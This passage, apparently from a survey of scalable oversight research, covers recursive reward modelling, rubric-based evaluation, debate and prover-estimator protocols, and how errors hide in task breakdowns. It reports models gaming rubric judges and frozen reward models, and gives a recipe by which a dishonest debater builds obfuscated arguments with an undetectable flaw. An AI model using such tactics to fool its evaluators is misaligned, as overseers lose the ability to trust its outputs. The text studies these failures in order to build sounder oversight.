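Here $x$ is a proposed breakdown, $y$ is an objection to it, and $\varphi(x,y)$ means that $x$ survives $y$. One agent proposes $x$, another looks for the most damaging $y$, and the person judges only whether that $x$ survives that $y$. The person never checks the "for all" part, that $x$ survives every objection, so a flawed breakdown passes if the second agent misses the one objection that would defeat it.

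### Who chooses the helper questions?

The four questions above are themselves a decomposition of the task "rate this breakdown". A person who asked only whether the subtasks were solvable and free of leaks would give the clause-by-clause list full marks. Leike and colleagues write that the decomposition of the evaluation has to be exhaustive, because the new agent might optimise any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction.

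So the choice of helper questions also needs a training signal, and the options are the same as before. Someone could write reference questions, but these would have their own omissions. People could rate the questions by how sensible they look, but people who rated plans that way in Planorama did little better than chance.

Leike and colleagues suggest two other sources. One is later real-world outcomes, which for the contract would mean waiting until an invoice is paid late and the supplier sues. The other is to have $A_2$ propose the questions and $A_1$ criticise them by naming what they leave out. The critic needs training too, so the regress continues, but the person's job gets smaller at each step because it's easier to see that "you haven't asked about definitions" is a fair objection than to think of it. The regress is harmless if it reaches a level where people judge well unaided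 and the critics above that level find the omissions that matter.

Rewarding a critic for finding omissions is difficult. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes evaluators that earned reward when their critiques resembled human ones. When the reward depended on how many of the human critiques an evaluator covered, it learned to write too many. A more balanced score worked at first, but in long training runs the evaluator began repeating the same critique. A critic of breakdowns would have a similar incentive to list every conceivable omission, and the overseer would have to work out which ones mattered.

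### Is judging easier than doing?

Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Recursive reward modelling depends on this assumption. If it is false, the helpers' tasks don't get easier down the chain, and the chain never reaches a task that a person can judge alone.

The standard argument that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but anyone can check a proposed trip quickly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can become a reliable verifier while the probability it gives to correct solutions grows by no more than a constant factor, so a model can learn to check solutions without learning to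 produce them.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers limited evidence from real models. Three models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, step by step. On nearly all problems, the share of steps a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had got right. This shows only that checking was more accurate than blind approval, since a model that approved every step would agree with the human annotators on exactly the steps it had got right.

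Leike and colleagues note that the assumption fails for questions with very few possible answers. Judging a bare "no" to "does this contract contain a ruinous clause?" is as hard as answering the question. They argue that the assumption holds again if the person also asks for an explanation. That works well for a "yes", since the explanation can point to clause 31 and the definition behind it. But a "no" is a claim about every combination of clauses, so it may have no short explanation that a person can check.

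The assumption can also fail when a task has many acceptable answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because one is enough, while a checker must be able to classify any answer it receives. For example, anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be hard to decide whether two networks drawn by someone else have the same structure. Checking a breakdown is often harder than writing one for the same reason. A competent lawyer could write a decent breakdown of the contract question fairly easily and might still struggle to spot the flaw in a polished one from a model.

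Judging can also be easier than producing and still not be accurate enough. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the gap between the two is especially wide in creative work, but adds that the judge there gives only an approximate opinion. Choosing outputs with such a judge raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is right, so it is of little help to an overseer looking for one ruinous clause.

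### How errors could grow along the chain

Even if each level is easier to judge than the one above, mistakes can add up. Suppose every evaluation relies on $b$ helpers and has a probability $\varepsilon$ of going wrong for reasons of its own. If $e_k$ is the probability that an evaluation at level $k$ is wrong, then in the worst case

$$e_1 = \varepsilon, \qquad e_k \le \varepsilon + b\,e_{k-1}.$$

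With four helpers and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the bound goes from 1% to $1 + 4 \times 1 = 5\%$, then $1 + 4 \times 5 = 21\%$ and $1 + 4 \times 21 = 85\%$. At a fifth level it would exceed 100% and be uninformative.

This is an upper bound because it assumes that any helper's mistake ruins the evaluation above it and that no two mistakes fall on the same case. But a helper can be wrong about something that doesn't matter, or the person may notice the mistake. The table shows how much the assumptions change the result.

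| Level | Worst case (%) | Independent errors, all of them fatal (%) | Checks catch half of helper errors (%) | Checks catch 90% of helper errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.9 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 21 | 19 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 85 | 57 | 15 | 1.6 |

The last two columns replace $b$ with $bc$, where $c$ is the share of helper errors that get past the checks. The bound levels off only if $bc < 1$, so with four helpers the checks must catch more than three quarters of the helpers' errors. If they catch 90%, the depth of the chain has almost no effect on the bound.

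Independent checks could catch most of the helpers' errors. If three helpers each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But three copies of one model, trained on the same feedback, will share many of their errors, and a vote can't catch the shared ones. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a more modest protection for models that solve problems recursively. Each subtask returns only its answer, so mistakes in its working don't carry over to other subtasks, although a wrong answer still reaches the parent task.

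Leike and colleagues treat the accumulation of errors as an open question. They suggest that using groups of agents, or training agents to look for mistakes, could reduce it. They argue by induction that if the errors stay bounded and each step produces an aligned agent, the whole chain is aligned.

The bound leaves out a problem that arises during training. The 1% describes an evaluator's errors on a fixed range of cases, but an agent in training moves towards the cases that its evaluator gets wrong, as it would with a predictor of assistive value. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari example in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model. Its score from that model kept rising while its real score collapsed. They therefore recommend collecting feedback throughout training.

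### Rubrics as broken-down evaluation

Recent systems mostly break evaluation down with rubrics instead of a chain of trained helpers. A rubric splits the task "how good is this answer?" into criteria, which are the subtasks. A judge model scores the answer on each one, and a weighted sum combines the scores.

A rubric for contract reviews might give 3 points for naming every limit on liability, 4 for spelling out the definitions behind each exception and 3 for listing the events that trigger an exception. A review that omits only the definitions earns 6 of the 10 points, a score of 0.6. If the rubric has no criterion on definitions, the same review scores 1.

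A model can write these rubrics, and developers now train models to write them well. They face the regress again, because they need a score for each rubric. They have mostly based these scores on human preferences, verified answers, or competition with the model that the rubric evaluates.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses preference data to train a rubric writer and a judge. (This is a different team from the one that gave people GPT-5-mini's subtasks.) Each example has a request, two answers and a label for the preferred answer. The rubric writer sees only the request. The judge then reads the rubric and both answers and picks one, and a pick that matches the label earns a reward of 1. Training alternates between the two models, first updating the judge while the rubric writer stays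 fixed, then the reverse.

In one test case, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. Other judge models gave too much weight to the word "war", and one of them preferred an answer about armed conflict. The trained rubric included a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars, and that rule decided the comparison.

Across ten benchmark scores, the trained pair picked the better answer 74.8% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for a similar pair that had learned only by imitation and 58.9% for an untrained model that wrote and applied its own rubrics. Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered the average to 72.4%. Xu and colleagues think a stronger judge gives the rubric writer a less noisy signal. Training the judge first also fits recursive reward modelling, where a developer trains the helpers that answer the small questions before using them to train anything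 else.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses preferences in a similar way to train a judge that scores one answer at a time. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) also rewards a rubric when the preferred answer gets the higher score, but warns that telling two answers apart is a different goal from being faithful to the task. For example, if the better of two contract reviews is also the only one with a summary table, a criterion that favours summary tables earns the full reward.

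Verified answers are a safer basis for learning evaluation criteria, where they exist. The recursive agents in SERA learned to write rubrics from attempts already labelled as successes or failures. *EvoLM* (2026) notes that RLCER, another such method, needs a program that checks answers, which limits it to tasks with a known right answer. EvoLM trains the rubric writer alongside the model that the rubrics evaluate, without outside labels.

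### A rubric writer that competes with the model

A fixed rubric stops being useful once most answers satisfy it. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, therefore train the rubric writer and the answering model against each other. For each question, the answering model writes several answers and the rubric writer writes several rubrics. A judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score, while a rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts:

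- *Discrimination*: how widely the rubric's scores for the answers are spread, measured by their standard deviation.
- *Diversity*: how much its criteria differ from one another in meaning.
- *Alignment*: how similar it is to a reference rubric.
- *Constructiveness*: how much the answers improve, according to the reference rubric, when the answering model revises them with the new rubric in view.

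Suppose a rubric scores four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, giving a standard deviation of about 0.22. When the answering model improves until all four score 0.8, the standard deviation falls to zero, and the rubric writer has to find more demanding criteria.

Ding and colleagues trained on medical questions. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, and higher scores are better. HealthBench Hard comes from the same family as the training questions, RaR-Medicine is a separate medical benchmark, and FollowBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. The models in the last three rows start from the model in the second row.

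| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitation of a stronger model | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without reference rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

The full method scored highest on all three benchmarks. Ding and colleagues also emphasise the version without reference rubrics, which kept most of the gain on HealthBench Hard. But on the other two benchmarks, that version scored below its starting point and far below the untrained model. Competition alone seems to have made the model specialise in the training questions, and the reference rubrics kept it useful on others.

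Each figure comes from a single run. The same judge model scored answers in training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that judge. The trained rubric writer was also not a strong evaluator by itself. When its rubrics were used to pick the better of two answers on a separate benchmark, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 51.9%, which is close to guessing.

The discrimination reward favours criteria that separate the current answers, but an overseer most needs criteria that expose errors the answers share. Suppose all four reviews of the contract miss the trap in the definition of a Service Event. A criterion about that definition then gives every review the same mark, so the rubric writer gets no discrimination reward for it. Preference training has the same problem, because a criterion that both answers fail can't help the judge choose between them. The constructiveness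 reward could help, but only if the reference rubric already covers the definitions.

*EvoRubric* (2026), a separate paper despite the name, adds a reward for agreement between peers, which could make a shared omission even more stable.

### How models game rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish fooling the judge that applies a rubric from exploiting what the rubric leaves out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and used a panel of three frontier models to check the judge's decisions.

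To measure how often the model fooled the judge, they took the criteria that the model had just learned to satisfy in the judge's view and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied the required point, or covered the right topic without making the required point. In the contract example, such a judge might accept an answer that only mentions clause 31 when the criterion requires it to explain how clause 31 and clause 1 together remove the cap.

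A better judge only partly made up for what the rubrics left out. Training with the strong judge still lowered the answers' overall quality, as rated without the rubrics, but by less than half as much as training with the weak one. After the model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics. When judging overall quality without them, the same panel preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something and only 8.6% for avoiding something.

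This is close to what Leike and colleagues feared an incomplete evaluation would cause. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they caution that the link to the balance of criteria is a correlation. Still, a rubric for breakdowns would probably have the same imbalance, because "includes a subtask on payment terms" is easier to write than "doesn't separate clauses that only make sense together", which requires someone to have thought of that failure.

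*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar divergence on HealthBench Hard, where the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score widened from 29% to as much as 44%. To counter this, the paper randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that template answers earn less reward, but this can't supply criteria missing from the original rubric.

### Critiques of critiques

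Two experiments with people each tested a single step of recursive reward modelling. Neither trained a helper on an easier evaluation task and then used it to train the next helper, so the results are evidence only about whether assisted judgement works at all.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer. They are a different team from the one behind the repair study. They gave 32 graduates five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered directly. Others read two answers, then wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Others read two of these critiques and the original answers, then wrote a critique of the critiques and gave their own answer. A critique of critiques takes about as much total work as five direct answers, so it should be compared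 with a vote that takes the same amount of work. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | One direct answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
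| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

People clearly did better when they could read critiques. The evidence for the extra level is weaker. It scored 0 to 4 points higher than a vote among ordinary critiques, and with 64 questions per set, differences of that size could easily be chance.

The results were also uneven when people judged the work of AI models that were better at the task. On hard mathematics questions, people alone got 43.8% right and Qwen2.5-72B got 63.3%. People who read the model's answers got 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques got 70.3%. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered this to 65.6%, and a third level of critique lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject. Wen and colleagues had removed all questions that the model always got wrong. On those questions, every answer and critique might repeat the same mistake,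 and an overseer would need the most help.

In their tests with models alone, Qwen2.5-14B's critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when the model read one right answer and one wrong answer, but only 1.1% of the time when both answers were wrong. In terms of the error bound, the check missed almost every shared error. These models are small and old, and newer ones would presumably do better, but the result shows why it matters that the checks are independent.

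### Research questions written by the model

Recchia and colleagues came closest to testing the choice of helper questions. In their second study, 106 freelancers each judged 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time (the true figure was 75%). Half of them also got research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, so the model had in effect broken down the evaluation of its own work.

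The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared among later participants, after the researchers added a bonus for correct answers and changed the instructions.

The earlier study had a similar outcome. In it, 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems, three of which the model had initially answered correctly. After the conversations, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting the model's first answers. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Anthropic's 2022 experiment on scalable oversight, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy. The researchers suspect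 that people did well partly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which would stop working once the model knows everything they do.

Ten other people did the research task without seeing any AI output. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 participants who had read GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that reading the answers lowered anyone's score, though such an effect would fit the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues observed.

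Splitting up the evaluation didn't help a model either. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke answers into factual claims, a search system checked each claim, and Claude combined the results into a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

The quality of GPT-4's research questions probably explains part of the failure. Experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one of its six questions was useful, but often fewer than half were, and the participants could not tell which. Nobody had trained GPT-4 to write research questions. The experts' judgements could serve as a training signal, but the experts had to know the right answers before they could say which questions would lead there.

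## When every part passes and the whole is still wrong

The experts in that study could at least tell which research questions pointed towards an error. Sometimes no question does, because every part of a breakdown passes inspection even though the whole is wrong. This can happen in three ways: the difficulty lies in recombining the parts, one part restates the whole task, or the error is spread so thinly across the parts that none of them looks wrong.

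### Where the difficulty can hide

In the clause-by-clause contract review, the hard part is combining the sub-answers. The review reports harm if any single clause is harmful, a rule that ignores how clauses interact. An overseer who checks only the sub-answers never examines this rule and so can miss the problem.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same failure in research. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new AI model isn't pursuing a hidden goal. To use invented numbers, suppose the odds that the model is safe start out even and each paper doubles them. If the papers are independent, the odds reach $2^{10} = 1024$ to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper would, which leaves a risk of about 33%. A reviewer could correctly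 find no fault in any paper and still underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

The two-step review, a summary followed by a verdict, restates the task because its second subtask is the original question with a summary attached. A restatement is harder to notice in a longer list. Nineteen questions about dates, parties and fees might be followed by "Are the remaining provisions acceptable?" An overseer could truthfully report having checked 19 of the 20 parts, though the twentieth contains nearly all the work. A crude test is to compare how long an overseer needs for the slowest part with how long they need for the whole task. This test wouldn't detect answer leakage, where the decomposer answers the hard question before it writes the subtasks.

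Thinly spread errors are a matter of arithmetic. If an answer needs 20 independent parts to be right and each is 95% likely to be right, the whole is right only

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

of the time. An overseer who accepts any part that is at least 95% likely to be right would accept all twenty, although the whole is probably wrong. For the whole to be right 95% of the time, each part would have to be right about 99.7% of the time, and few people can tell 95% from 99.7% by reading.

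Spot checks don't help much either when a single flaw can ruin the whole breakdown. If one of 100 parts is flawed and the overseer checks five at random, the chance of finding it is $5/100 = 5\%$. The chance of finding at least one flawed part rises to 42% when ten are flawed and 77% when 25 are, so spot checks work for breakdowns that go wrong only when many parts are flawed.

### Paying a planner for good parts

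Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose a way to train a decomposer that depends directly on good parts adding up to a good whole. They want people to keep a role in training even when the model is far more capable than they are, partly because people's values change. So they keep a human-level AI in the loop and regularly retrain it on human feedback. One step of training goes like this:

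1. The planner splits a hard task into subtasks.
2. The human-level AI solves each subtask and scores each solution for how well it fits human values.
3. The planner combines the solutions into an answer.
4. A program checks whether that answer is correct.

If $R$ is the program's score and $r_i$ is the score for part $i$, the planner's reward is

$$R + \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i.$$

Nobody judges whether the combined answer fits human values. Mai and colleagues assume that a planner rewarded for good parts will also learn to combine them in good ways, which they call *part-to-complete generalization*. They hope it will work like weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model trained on a weaker model's judgements learns what those judgements were meant to capture.

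Their own example shows how the assumption could fail. An assistant has to book a restaurant that suits everyone in a group, and it has three harmless subtasks: ask one person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that everyone likes, and book a table. A sensible planner asks everyone, finds the overlap and makes one booking. A bad planner books a table at every restaurant each person mentions before looking for the overlap. With six guests who each name three restaurants, it would make 18 bookings.

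Both planners use the same three subtasks, so the overseer could give them the same scores. If the program only confirms that the group has a table at a place everyone likes, $R$ is the same too. Mai and colleagues argue that the model is unlikely to game the combination step because it would have to satisfy many independent checks at once. But in the restaurant example the parts are fine, so the bad combination satisfies every check on them.

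Another problem with the sum is that it rewards breaking a task into more parts. The table assumes that the program's score is 0 or 1 and that the overseer gives every part 0.9.

| Breakdown | Final answer | Reward with the sum | Reward with the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 substantial parts | right | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 12 small parts | right | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| 12 small parts | wrong | 10.8 | 0.9 |

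A wrong answer split into twelve parts earns almost three times as much reward as a right answer split into three. The same incentive led to trivial subtasks in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Switching to an average would remove this incentive but would still reward leaving out a hard part.

### Three proposed remedies

Mai and colleagues suggest restricting how the planner may combine parts, for example to simple sequences or trees. In the restaurant example, the bad planner loops over restaurants inside a loop over guests, so a ban on nested loops would stop it. But a planner could still book each guest's favourite restaurant with a single loop, making six bookings instead of 18. A restriction like this rules out combinations that somebody has already thought of.

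They also suggest balancing the difficulty of the parts. If every subtask is very easy, the hard reasoning has to happen in the combination step, where nobody checks it. The planner should therefore aim for subtasks that take roughly human-level ability to understand. A different kind of experiment gives some support for a middle size. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) varied the number of subgoals given to three simulated agents. Each agent succeeded most often when the size of its subgoals matched the progress it could reliably control. When subgoals were very small, minor errors at each stage accumulated. This result concerns whether the agent reaches the goal, so the best size for an overseer may be different.

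Their last suggestion is to have the overseer judge a summary of the complete solution. The summary "Book every restaurant that anyone mentions, then choose one" would reveal the problem, but "Book a restaurant that suits everyone" would not, even though it also describes the result fairly. Whether the remedy works therefore depends on who writes the summary and what reward they get for it.

The paper proposes this method but doesn't test it. The project's web page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, lists the paper and a talk but no experiments, and no later test seems to exist. The closest evidence is discouraging, since people rated Wu and colleagues' whole-book summaries lower than the separate steps. But a planner that chose its own splits might do better than their fixed rule for splitting books.

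The method also needs a program that can check the final answer, and most tasks that need oversight don't have one. Without $R$, the reward would consist entirely of scores for the parts.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Thinly spread errors first attracted attention in experiments on AI debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a less expert judge picks the winner. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people played all the roles and debated physics questions. The judges had to pass a short test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would be hard for them.

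The researchers first found cruder tricks in their experiments. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each true but misleading together, which corresponds to hiding the difficulty in recombination. The researchers addressed this by changing the rules to let the opponent challenge the step from the claims to the answer. A dishonest debater could also restate the task by returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could understand. The researchers addressed this with a rule that deducted part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next.

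The researchers found no such rule for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false and the argument must contain a flaw, but neither knows where it is. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim $F$. They pick a claim $A$ that, as far as either debater can tell, is about 50% likely to be true, then assert two things:

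- $A$
- $A \Rightarrow F$ (if $A$ is true, so is $F$)

Because $F$ is false, exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. To defend $A$, the debater picks another uncertain claim $B$ and asserts:

- $B \Rightarrow A$
- $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$

Splitting $A \Rightarrow F$ in the same way gives four claims. Exactly one is false, so each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false, so each is 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who examines any one of them will almost certainly agree with it.

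Rejecting all long arguments wouldn't solve this, because true conclusions can also need them. In the physics debates, honest arguments that were less than half written out already had about 30 claims each. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Their evidence is a set of worked examples rather than measurements. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also acknowledged that some obfuscated arguments look suspicious. For example, a debater might claim that a number has no factors below some point and none above it. An opponent could reply that finding factors is known to be hard, so failing to find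 one is weak evidence that none exists.

A reply in the discussion under the post describes an equivalent of this debate problem in iterated amplification, where a decomposition includes questions the model can't answer. An overseer can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without working through the whole tree. None of this has to be intentional. If overseers approve breakdowns in which every part looks at least 95% likely, training will favour breakdowns with many such parts, whether or not the whole is right.

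In the contract example, such a breakdown can look honest. The forty clauses form 9,880 groups of three, and a decomposer could make each group a subtask and ask whether its three clauses are harmful together. Unlike the clause-by-clause list, this breakdown includes the trap, in the group with clauses 1, 9 and 31. But an overseer who checked five groups at random would find that group about 0.05% of the time.

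### Prover-estimator debate

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws. This requires the argument either to be short or to stay correct unless it has many flaws. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) state the second case as a precise condition and design a debate protocol around it. The first version of their protocol appeared in 2025.

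In the debate, a *prover* answers a question and splits its answer into subclaims. An *estimator* gives the probability that each subclaim is true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim, marks the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. The splitting ends at a claim small enough for a person to check directly.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that a large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but nobody can find its factors. The prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. Exactly one of these claims is false. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to point to the false one, which means finding a factor. Here the estimator can instead give each claim a 90% probability of being true and add that exactly one of the ten is false.

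Now the prover has to show that 90% is wrong for some range. If it says "too low", it gains $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when the claim is false. Since it can't tell the ranges apart, its average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Hiding the flaw from everyone therefore no longer helps the prover, because it has hidden the flaw from itself as well.

A dishonest estimator might try to win by doubting everything. To prevent this, the protocol rewards the prover when the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent. For example, if the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 40%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%, the prover can earn a reward of 0.5, up to a scaling factor. If the estimator instead gives low probabilities all the way down, the prover can follow the error until a person judges the last claim and contradicts the estimator.

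### Which breakdowns are stable

This works only if small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. Let $z$ be the right answers to the subclaims and $M(z)$ the answer that the recombination rule gives. Replace $z$ with random answers $z'$ in which each answer is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The errors may occur together in any pattern. The breakdown is *$\rho$-stable* if, for every $\varepsilon$,

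$$P\left[M(z') \neq M(z)\right] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A small $\rho$ means the conclusion can survive some mistakes. The table shows three recombination rules. Its last column gives the largest possible chance that the whole changes when each part has a 1% chance of being wrong.

| Recombination rule | $\rho$ | Whole changes (at most) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of studies, two thirds in favour | 4 | 4% |
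| Majority of studies, 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 50% |
| All of 100 steps must hold | 100 | 100% |

For the two-thirds majority, a sixth of all studies would have to be wrong to change the result. That is a quarter of the studies in favour, so $\rho$ is 4. With 50 of 99 in favour, a single wrong study is enough. Long proofs fail the condition for the same reason the hundred-step argument does.

In the contract example, the condition works very differently for "yes" and "no". With the breakdown into 9,880 groups of clauses, if the prover says that the contract is harmful, only the answer for the group with the trap matters, so $\rho$ is 1. If the contract is safe and the prover says so, all 9,880 answers have to be right, so $\rho$ is 9,880. To show that a contract is safe, a prover would need a different argument, such as one based on a clause stating that the liability cap overrides everything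 else in the document.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things. If the prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable breakdown, then it can secure a certain average reward by being honest, whatever the estimator does. With $h$ levels of splitting, that reward is at least $1/\rho^{h+1}$. In the other direction, for every prover there is an estimator, using a limited amount of extra computation, that holds the prover's average reward to at most

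$$\frac{P(\text{prover's answer is right})}{\rho^{h+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is an error that the estimator can shrink by computing more. This limit holds even if the breakdown is unstable or nobody can answer the subclaims. So the protocol rejects some true claims when the prover has no stable argument for them, but it doesn't reward false ones.

The reward can be very small. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, an honest prover can secure $1/256 \approx 0.0039$, while one that is right 80% of the time gets at most 0.0031 plus $\eta$. Keeping $\eta$ below the difference of about 0.0008 may require an estimator that uses a great deal of computation. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor $2^{3k}$ for $k$ subclaims per split, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it requires the right answers, so a developer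 would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for any particular one.

The main theorem in the 2025 version had an error because the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who have since joined the paper found and corrected the error.

### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

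Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of breakdowns. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the first debater, Alice, gives a breakdown with an answer to every part. If the second debater, Bob, shows that the breakdown is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities he computes from the recombination rule, and the debate continues on that part.

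Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the studies on a question support her answer, when at most half do. At least a sixth of all the studies must then be wrongly labelled as supporting it. If Bob checks a random study from her two thirds, he catches her with a probability of at least $\frac{1/6}{2/3} = 1/4$, without needing to know in advance which studies are mislabelled. In general, he catches a false claim with a probability of at least $1/\rho$ per level, or $1/\rho^h$ over $h$ levels. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so he would need about 190 runs to catch a false claim 95% of the time. Each run needs one human judgement. If every claim splits into 99 parts, checking everything at the bottom would take about 970,000 judgements.

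This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses people only by asking them questions and reading their answers. If every level of the best breakdown has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, finding a flaw takes on the order of $\rho^h$ questions. So when a single hidden error can overturn an argument, any method of this type, not just these two protocols, has to check a large share of the argument.

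Both protocols assume that the recombination rule gives the right answer whenever the sub-answers are right. The clause-by-clause list breaks that assumption because its sub-answers are all right but its conclusion is wrong. Somebody has to notice this and reject the list before the debate begins. Stability therefore protects against thinly spread errors but not against a difficulty hidden in recombination. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly objects that existing oversight methods in general treat recombination as straightforward, while real evidence consists of uncertain findings that depend on one another.

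### First attempts at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for finding the estimator's mistakes and for reaching right answers. Stronger models judged the final subclaims.

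The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting point. The prover's breakdowns were often incoherent. In one debate, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. Guan and Hou saw similar problems in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Guan and Hou argue that rewards that favour honesty in theory don't necessarily produce it under ordinary training, and that the failure isn't only a matter of scale. But their models were very small by current standards, the debates were shallow, and nothing in the reward required subclaims to be relevant. They say the result doesn't refute the protocol. Their experiment didn't include a test with hidden flaws, so it provides no evidence on whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments. It does suggest that a developer should teach the prover to write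 coherent breakdowns before starting the debates.

Google DeepMind got a more encouraging result with another form of debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a model trained directly on an AI judge's scores learned to exploit the judge, and that training through debate reduced the exploitation. The researchers could measure this because the tasks were math problems with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well debate works when no answer is known.

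### Testing whether the parts expose errors

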